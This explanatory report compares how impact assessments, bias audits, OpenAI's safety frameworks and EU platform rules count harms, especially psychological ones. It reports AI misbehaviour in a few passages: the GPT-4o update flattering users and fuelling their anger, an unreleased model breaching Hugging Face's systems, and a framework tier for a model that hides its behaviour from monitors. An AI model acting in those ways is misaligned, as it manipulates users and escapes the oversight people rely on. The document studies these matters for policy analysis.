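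The low score may still be right. The model deals with claims that have ended or gone dormant, staff check a random sample of the closed cases, and anyone who enquires gets a proper recalculation. But the form doesn't contain enough information to tell. Even lost money, the easiest harm to measure, lacks a usable figure. The department said the model was 90% accurate at spotting claims that need no change. If that means one closed case in ten should have stayed open, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. If it means the model finds 90% of the cases that need no change, we can't work out from it how many underpaid people the model misses.

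Other assessments may be better than this one. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines another, for a system that sorts temporary visa applications. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse. The immigration department consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. It rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, and rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer.

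The researchers compared this with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Many posts were about waiting. One person reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once and she feared it would do so again. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment does not adequately capture waiting and uncertainty as harms.

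People who post on a forum are not typical applicants, and their complaints were about the whole visa process. The sorting system may even have shortened the average wait by approving simple cases quickly. But the department has the date of every application and decision, so it could compare waiting times before and after it introduced the system. Delay is therefore another serious effect that officials could easily have measured. It is easy to overlook on a form that concentrates on the effects of a decision, because applicants suffer from delay while they wait for one.

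Canada also publishes a register of government AI, first released in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed its 409 systems in *Bureaucratic Silences*, 86% of which were for internal use. They found that the register describes what the technology can do but mostly leaves out the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using it. A reader would learn little from it about whether officials rely on these tools too much.

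### Assessors notice what the form mentions

An impact assessment template can influence what its users worry about. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) ran a classroom exercise in which 38 university students played scientists, product managers and user representatives at a company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams had a general-purpose version of the chatbot, and half had one that interviewed job candidates. Each team completed a template from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a council of US federal technology officials.

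Microsoft's template specifically mentioned stereotyping, and five students who had used it later listed stereotyping among their main concerns. Nobody who had used the other templates did. Only the American template had a question about children, and several students who had used it raised effects on children. Half of all the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent.

The exercise lasted one 80-minute class, the products were imaginary, and the researchers ran no tests of statistical significance. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that adding a question is an easy way to bring a neglected harm into an assessment. People can also think of psychological harms before they see any template, as several students assessing the general-purpose chatbot did when they worried that users would rely on it too much or that it would persuade them of false things.

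Johnson and Heidari measured what the students were concerned about, so their results don't show whether a longer form would lead a company to study dependence or just write a sentence about it.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City takes a much narrower approach. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants the tool selects, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio.

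Suppose a program selects 50% of men and 38% of women for interview. The impact ratio for women is:

0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and keep using the program. The employer may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

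This number is clear and easy to calculate and compare, but it leaves out a lot, including how many people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of 12 percentage points would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the program treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the program chose the right people. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, and so would one that wrongly rejected 95% of qualified men and 95% of qualified women. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also counts each application separately, so someone who gives up looking for work after 200 automatic rejections appears only as 200 unsuccessful applications.

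An employer could improve the ratio without improving its hiring. If the program selected two more women in every hundred, the rate would rise to 40% and the ratio to exactly 0.8. Those women would benefit if the employer considered them seriously, but if the interviewers rejected them all, the ratio would still rise and the employer would hire no more women than before. Metcalf and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

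Employers also decide whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for audits on employers' websites and found very few. A missing audit may mean the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or believes its tool falls outside the rules, and an outsider can't tell which. State auditors later found weaknesses in the city's enforcement. Most job applicants will never see a ratio, so its precision is of limited help to them.

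### What each regime counts as harm

The other main regimes define harm more broadly than New York City does, but mostly in terms of rights and discrimination.

| Regime | What counts as harm | How the assessor reports it | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and ecosystems | Ratings with points, and short explanations | Can appear under "health and well-being" |
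| New York City hiring audits | Lower selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity | A ratio | Not covered |
| EU fundamental rights assessment (not yet in force) | Specific risks to the people affected, especially to their fundamental rights | A written description | Possible, since the EU's charter of rights protects "mental integrity" |
| US federal agencies | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | A written analysis | Not named in that list |
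| Colorado's AI Act (repealed before it took effect) | Unlawful discrimination by an algorithm | A written analysis | Not covered in itself |

The EU's wording covers psychological harm most easily. A careful hospital or housing office could use it to examine whether a system frightens people or wears them down. But the EU requires no particular method for describing risks, so assessors will probably begin with those that already have case law and statistics, such as discrimination. Under New York City's law and Colorado's original law, a system that caused every applicant the same distress would have raised no concern.

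These laws also assume that harm comes from a decision about somebody. That suits a benefits system, where the important event is a refusal, but not a chatbot that influences a user over hundreds of conversations and never makes a formal decision.

### Do the assessments change systems?

The clearest evidence of change comes from outside audits. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products and found that they were least accurate for women with dark skin. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared the audited products with others, and Metcalf and colleagues report that the audited ones were by then significantly less biased. The companies may have differed in other ways, but published accuracy figures that named particular products gave the audited companies a strong reason to act. No law required these audits, and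 the researchers had no power to order changes.

There is less evidence that official assessments change systems. For the visa system, reviewers from Canada's National Research Council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the immigration department weighed the trade-off and kept its simpler decision trees because they were easier to explain. The strongest official examples are from outside Canada. Some high-impact uses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs ended or went back to pre-deployment around the compliance deadline, and Microsoft changed Copilot after the Dutch privacy assessment.

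Published assessments probably understate the influence of Canada's scheme. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second version as the final result. A project that officials abandoned after a worrying first score might never appear. For the same reason, no one can show from the published forms that the scheme has stopped anything.

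### In defence of measuring discrimination

Supporters of bias tests can fairly argue that discrimination is a serious harm as well as an easy one to measure. It can deprive people of jobs, homes and benefits, and it affects whole groups. Measuring it also helps outsiders challenge companies. A rejected applicant doesn't have to prove what a company intended if an auditor can show that its program rejects women far more often than men. Gender Shades worked because it reported numbers. The companies could have ignored a warning that face-analysis software "may raise fairness concerns" much more easily.

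This is a convincing reason to keep the tests, and critics who want broader assessments should be careful not to replace an enforceable ratio with vague concerns. But a system that treats people equally can still cause harm. Data & Society points out that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes a mistake, and can deter people from joining a protest when it works as designed. Correcting its errors reduces wrongful arrests but could deter more people from protesting.

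The history of these tests suggests that assessors choose what to measure partly because of the law, and not only because it is easy to measure. Discrimination was already illegal, so companies had a reason to calculate error rates for different groups, and researchers had a reason to improve the methods. There has been no comparable legal pressure to measure dependence or loneliness, even though psychologists have standard questionnaires for loneliness. A hiring company that ignores its impact ratio risks a lawsuit, but most of these regimes don't require it to examine how its software affects applicants' mental health.

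## Which harms do frontier AI frameworks count?

Developers of the most capable AI models already test for some grave harms that have never happened. OpenAI, for example, checks whether its major models can help someone make a biological weapon, though no terrorist is known to have killed thousands with a chatbot's help. But OpenAI's frameworks leave out or barely develop other potentially grave harms, including most psychological ones, and the company's stated reasons are only partly about measurement.

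### What happens when a harm is on the list

A company can interrupt its work over a harm that its framework lists. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

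OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards on 3 September.

The threshold was not the only reason for the pause, since a real breach had occurred at Hugging Face. But evidence of what the model could do was enough for OpenAI to act before a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework has no comparable trigger for psychological harm.

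### Five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria in the table. The last column applies them to a user who slowly becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

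| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Slow-building emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably meets it |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly meets it |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Unknown |
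| Net new | Not possible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt immediately once it happens, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Mostly fails |

A chatbot's warmth could lead to severe harm in several steps. For example, a lonely man might become more attached to a warm chatbot, see less of his friends, and have nobody to call when he has a breakdown two years later. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots provides good evidence for the first step, but the evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

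Whether this harm counts as severe depends on how often heightened attachment to ChatGPT leads to grave harm, which nobody has measured. OpenAI's estimate for autumn 2025 implies that about 1.2 million weekly users showed signs of such attachment. If one in 400 of them came to grave harm as a result, that would be 3,000 people, enough to meet the framework's threshold, but at one in 100,000 it would be 12. The framework also doesn't specify whether a psychiatric breakdown counts as a "grave injury".

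The measurement criterion fits dependence on chatbots poorly for a different reason. OpenAI tests what a model can do, using a version that almost never refuses, because a determined criminal would try to get around the refusals. But a chatbot's ability to make somebody dependent matters less than how it normally behaves. The framework considers two main routes to harm, a malicious user and a "misaligned" model that causes harm on its own. Dependence may fit neither, because the user has no malicious intent and the model may be behaving much as its developer trained it to.

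People formed attachments to simpler chatbots before 2021, so dependence is not new either. However, the criterion also covers scale and cost, and no earlier product could give hundreds of millions of people a fluent chatbot to confide in at any hour for almost no money.

Dependence has the most difficulty meeting the fifth criterion, because it builds up slowly and a developer can change the product or a doctor can treat the user. A resulting death would be irremediable, but the earlier stages usually would not be.

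The argument for this criterion is sensible. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the five criteria identify risks that the company needs to prepare for in advance. Advance preparation matters more for an engineered virus, which a developer can't recall, than for a chatbot that turns out to make people lonelier, which the developer can correct. OpenAI also argues that a high bar gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers less severe ones.

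The argument holds only if somebody notices the slow harm in time to correct it. A developer that doesn't record how its chatbot's users are doing before release, or follow them afterwards, may not discover the harm for years. The planners in the woodland example missed a slow loss in the same way. Follow-up has to replace preparation for slow harms, but the five criteria don't require follow-up.

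### Why OpenAI moved persuasion elsewhere

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI gave several reasons. Its rules for model behaviour already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it would keep investigating misuse such as influence operations, in which a government or group covertly tries to sway public opinion. It also argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. Finally, it said persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, given the framework's definition of severe harm.

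In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the 2023 threshold and rejects this reasoning, arguing that persuasion may well need a wider social response but that this doesn't excuse the company from preparing for it.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion can't explain much of OpenAI's decision, because researchers can test it with ordinary survey experiments, as Chen and colleagues did with seven models. The finding that eight weeks of covert argument barely changed voters' views gives some support to OpenAI's position on severity, at least for politics. But a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest could also get people to empty their bank accounts or help with an attack, so it is hard to see why persuasion could never pose a severe risk.

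Nuclear and radiological weapons are a better example of measurement affecting the list. In the same revision, OpenAI moved them to its "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. This catastrophic harm became a lower priority partly because the company could not test for it properly, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Another reason was that building a bomb also requires fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

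OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for all its research categories, but it did not include persuasion among them. Keeping persuasion as a research category would have taken little effort and let the company decide later how to handle it.

OpenAI may change the 2025 criteria. In August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI cited monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security as its reasons, but did not mention users' mental health. Its *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

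### Fifty deaths in a single incident

New laws have made OpenAI use a wider definition of serious harm alongside its own. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company called its older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It counts more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, if they arise from a single incident. The older document's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but it does not require them to come from one event.

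For psychological harm, the words "single incident" may matter more than the lower number. If a released virus kills 60 people, that is clearly one incident. If 60 people in 20 countries die by suicide over a year after long conversations with the same chatbot, a lawyer could call that 60 incidents, none of which would reach the threshold. Another lawyer could argue that one faulty update caused all the deaths, so they should count together. That argument is stronger if the harm began suddenly after a known release than if it built up across a dozen versions.

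The new document covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for the first three. A Tier 2 model in the weapons category, for example, can give a novice meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat. Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

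Monitoring has advantages over pre-release testing for some kinds of manipulation. A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive posts about an election, but not whether anybody will use it for that. After release, investigators can look for groups of accounts that push the same story, as they already do with influence operations.

The novelty of the subject is a less convincing reason for not setting tiers for manipulation. OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, yet it wrote them down. The top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from its monitors. Tiers for manipulation could be just as tentative. The lowest might describe a model that persuades about as well as a campaign advertisement, and the highest a model that can get most people to hand over their savings.

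Even so, such tiers might not cover a user's dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for logging off could arguably fit the definition, but the examples would not prompt an assessor to look for it.

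The EU's rules are broader. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The chapter's chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page that it offers developers one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists. They estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether the level is acceptable, and add safeguards and repeat the process if it isn't.

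The GPAI Code of Practice also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the types to consider as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Widespread dependence on chatbots could count as a risk to public health or societal well-being. Developers must also write scenarios of how each risk they identify could happen, which suits harms that could plausibly occur but have no known rate.

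| | OpenAI's own framework, 2025 | OpenAI's framework for regulators, 2026 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in a single incident | The developer judges whether a risk is acceptable |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Named, but without tiers | Developers must assess it |
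| Users' mental health | Outside the tracked categories | Not named | Could come under public health |

OpenAI's public document names only the four compulsory risks and shows little sign of the broad part of the code. The document summarizes a longer process, so the company may have considered public health and decided that no further risk qualified, but a reader can't tell. When a rule names some harms and leaves the rest to developers, they are likely to work mostly on the named ones, as happened when students filled in templates, only some of which mentioned stereotyping.

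### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's new framework is dated 15 April 2025. Nine days later, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The framework covers small updates mainly when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so a change in personality would normally fall outside it.

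The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusting the models to earn higher scores. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This was a small cumulative effect inside one company.

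The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, did not stop the release. The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version, and those with the update seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had no test for it in the release process. Its research on emotional reliance was not part of that process either.

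OpenAI weighed good figures against a vague unease and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Sycophancy was not hard to measure, so this was not purely a case of favouring numbers over judgement. Cheng and colleagues later measured it in eleven models. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company could have written a similar test before April 2025 but had not made it a priority.

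People tend to like being agreed with, so approval in the user trial rose with the behaviour that should have worried OpenAI. This made the trial worse than a noisy measure of harm, because its results counted in favour of release. Anthropic later found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude.

The outcome alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have sided with its testers. OpenAI has not published how often its staff feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. The case is good evidence of a gap in testing but much weaker evidence of serious harm, because OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people the update hurt, if any.

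OpenAI promised to consider blocking releases over problems with behaviour, including personality and deception. It would do so based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even if user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It admitted that it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

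### Tests for emotional reliance

Tests of psychological risk followed within six months. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. It had already tested for suicide and self-harm. It defines unhealthy reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's real relationships, well-being or obligations.

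OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. In the test, another AI model judges whether replies to difficult conversations break OpenAI's policies. The version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August passed 50.7% of the cases on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on delusions, psychosis and mania, its two lowest scores in a table of 13 categories. The version released on 3 October passed 97.6% and 92.6%.

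OpenAI could not have known the August scores at the time because the tests were created later. In a post after the August launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail most of the hardest cases.

The automated scores may overstate the later improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score poorly, and it designed the update to fix those problems. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI found a smaller change, with 42% fewer undesirable replies on emotional reliance than from GPT-4o. They used a different older model for comparison, so their result does not contradict the automated scores, but it is a useful check on them.

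The clinicians also reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time, so a pass rate of 97.6% looks more exact than the judgement behind it. But this level of agreement was good enough for OpenAI to adopt the tests, so imperfect agreement is not a reason to leave such a harm out.

A more serious limit is that the tests score only what the model writes. A chatbot could pass every test by reminding a woman to phone her sister, even if she never phones and talks to the chatbot for longer every month. To detect that, OpenAI would have to follow the same people over time. The tests are still worth having, because a chatbot that tells users they need nobody else is probably more dangerous than one that doesn't.

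OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18, and reports that Astra did better than the previous model on all six. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of all ages, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency.

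OpenAI also combines warning signs from several conversations to detect danger that becomes clear only gradually. It has limited this method to self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore biology and cybersecurity next. A similar method might suit emotional dependence, which can develop without any single message looking alarming, but it would require keeping more information about users' private lives.

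These tests weaken the claim that frontier developers ignore psychological harm, since OpenAI now measures some of it before release. But results for cyber capability still have much larger consequences. A Critical result there requires safeguards even during development, while the October addendum reports scores for emotional reliance without stating what score would stop a release.

### What developers report

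OpenAI is only one company, and it has published a lot about its mistakes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture. It scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Anka Reuel, who co-led the study, was also a vice-chair for the EU code.

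A report scored 0 on a topic if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.30 in its release reports, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

The gap between developers and outsiders partly reflects how the team found its sources. It searched for outside studies about these seven topics, so those studies had something to score. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The scores also cover only what companies publish, and a company may run tests without publishing the results. The low average for developers is still informative, because a regulator or customer can use only what is public.

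Developers became less willing to publish measures they already had of environmental costs and bias. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, as many developers that had reported energy use and emissions stopped doing so. The team interviewed ten people at AI developers. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything", and another said bias was not a priority in the current political climate.

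The team attributes thin reporting on other topics, such as privacy and moderators' working conditions, to a lack of reliable ways to measure them. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. Interviewees said this was because it is easier to define and test than most social impacts, and because a chatbot that produces it embarrasses the company. Since both explanations apply to the same topic, the scores can't show which matters more. One interviewee said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps to sell the product, affects business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

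Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, from their study. These effects depend on how people use a model, whereas the seven topics are largely within the developer's control and can often be assessed before anyone builds a product with the model. This limit is reasonable for a study that had to score hundreds of documents consistently, but it means that a developer could score 3 on every topic without checking whether its users were becoming lonelier.

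## What happened when EU law required mental well-being to be assessed?

AI developers can mostly choose which effects on users they report. But since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest social media companies in the EU to assess risks to mental well-being, among other risks. If assessors neglect psychological harm only because no rule requires them to consider it, these companies' reports should cover it well. Both video feeds and chatbots can keep a lonely teenager awake, but they are different products, so the comparison is imperfect.

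### A duty that repeats every year

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess four groups of risks. The first three are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and harm to public debate, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being".

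A company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether its recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, contributes to it. Recital 81, an explanatory note, mentions designs that may cause addictive behaviour.

This wording removes some of the obstacles that residents near Three Mile Island faced. The harm can be merely foreseeable, and it doesn't have to result from a change in the physical environment. But the Act doesn't define "serious", and it sets no unit, baseline or significance threshold for mental well-being.

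Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. An independent auditor checks the work, and the company publishes a version of the assessment and audit reports. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

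Companies can take a long time to publish their assessments. Snap, which runs Snapchat, dated its first one August 2023, but the first nineteen services did not publish their reports until late 2024.

### What the platforms wrote

X, formerly Twitter, warned in its 2023 report that "heavy usage of social media may lead to increased risk for depression", and also listed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety and isolation. In response, it cited a "policy prohibiting users from promoting or encouraging suicide or self-harm". The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) quotes both passages and points out that the policy does little, if anything, about heavy use. The policy may protect someone from a cruel message, but it does not help someone who scrolls through football clips until dawn, which breaks no rule.

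YouTube's report addressed design more directly. It considered "the risk that YouTube stimulates behavioural addictions in children" and described reminders to take a break or go to bed. YouTube had also turned off autoplay in its children's app and for supervised accounts. These measures address the stated risk, but neither YouTube's assessment nor its audit report explained how anyone had tested whether they worked.

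The table summarises what the coordination group, and separately the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), found in the first reports.

| Service | What the first report covered | What reviewers found missing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Behavioural addiction in children, linked to design | Evidence that reminders and time limits work |
| X | Mental illness linked to heavy use | A measure that reduces heavy use |
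| Facebook | "Problematic use", mentioned once in 95 pages | How the product's own features may encourage it |
| TikTok | Some risks to well-being, with screen-time limits for minors | How design contributes to overuse, and whether the limits work |
| Snapchat | Seven pages on well-being, mostly about content | How features such as disappearing messages may encourage overuse |

Even where companies rated their risks, the ratings were hard to compare. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that the 2024 reports used different scales for severity. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X five, while Google had no scale. The companies also judged severity by different criteria. TikTok, for instance, considered whether an impact was physical or psychological, while Google considered only how widespread a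 harm was and whether it could be put right.

### What the reviewers found

The coordination group, made up of civil society organisations that want strict enforcement, concentrated on reports from Google, Meta, TikTok and X. It criticised Meta for treating mental health as a factor in every other risk instead of a risk in its own right. Meta's approach makes some sense for harassment and videos about self-harm, which can both damage mental health. But overuse doesn't fit under any of the other headings, so the reports barely covered it.

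The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more positive. It called the first round an important step because major platforms had never assessed and reported on such risks in this way. But it found that many companies concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of their own products. The reports contained so few metrics and methods that the institute thought they provided no new information about the risks or whether the safeguards worked.

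The platforms probably already had some of the missing data. The institute notes that Snap and Instagram already survey their users, and that platforms run experiments when they change a product. A company that tests whether a new feature keeps people watching longer could also report the result as a possible sign of overuse.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three rounds of risk assessment reports, from 2023 to 2025, by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), it noted some progress but found that the reports, which often exceeded 100 pages, still contained vague statements, irrelevant figures and claims without evidence. It asked whether they were simply "tick-box exercises". The center studied how the platforms assessed risks to human rights, which it says got less attention than other risks. The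 companies may have handled mental well-being better, so the criticism may not fully apply to it.

The official review was the least critical. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must report every year on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. According to Watolla, the Board's first report, in 2025, grouped the risks under the Act's four headings and did not identify which were most common. It listed safeguards without judging whether they worked, and the Board declined to call them best or even good practices. Regulators have a reason to be cautious, because a company could later quote their praise in its defence.

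Watolla, a researcher at a Berlin internet institute, also accuses the Board of covering only risks that have already materialised, but this seems to be a misreading. In the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board says its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised".

The companies had a partial excuse for the thin first reports, because the Commission had not issued formal guidance on how to assess these risks. Its rules for auditors also recommended no standard definitions, methods or datasets. An auditor could confirm that YouTube sent its bedtime reminders, but had no agreed way to judge whether the reminders worked well enough.

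### The case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The finding covered endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constant new content can put users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour.

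The Commission said TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. An app's ordinary records can supply these figures without a new psychological test, so it is hard to blame the omission on difficulty of measurement.

Neither figure measures harm directly. Suppose TikTok found that 8% of its users aged 13 to 15 were watching after midnight on school nights. Some of them might have been awake anyway. But TikTok could introduce a compulsory night-time break for a random half of users in this age group and compare their late-night viewing with that of the other half. That would show whether the break reduced night-time use, though not whether anyone became less depressed.

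The Commission also doubted TikTok's existing safeguards because users could easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested disabling endless scrolling over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender system.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

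The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites documents from American litigation in which TikTok's teams expected time-management tools to have little impact on harmful use by minors. The coordination group describes similar evidence as an allegation. If the documents are accurate, TikTok had reason to doubt that its time limits worked and left this out of the assessment.

A second set of preliminary findings, in July 2026, concerned the safety of minors, including the risks of cyberbullying and predatory behaviour, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

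The third set, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects where this repetition can be harmful. The effect is cumulative, so each video on its own may be harmless and within the rules. The Commission found fault with both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures to reduce it.

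Amnesty International had already raised the problem in research published in 2023 and 2025, which described how TikTok's feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer (2026) says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission's findings closely match this research. The case may become strong evidence of neglect, but the Commission's findings are still preliminary, and TikTok disputes the regulator's view of its platform.

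### How TikTok rated the risk

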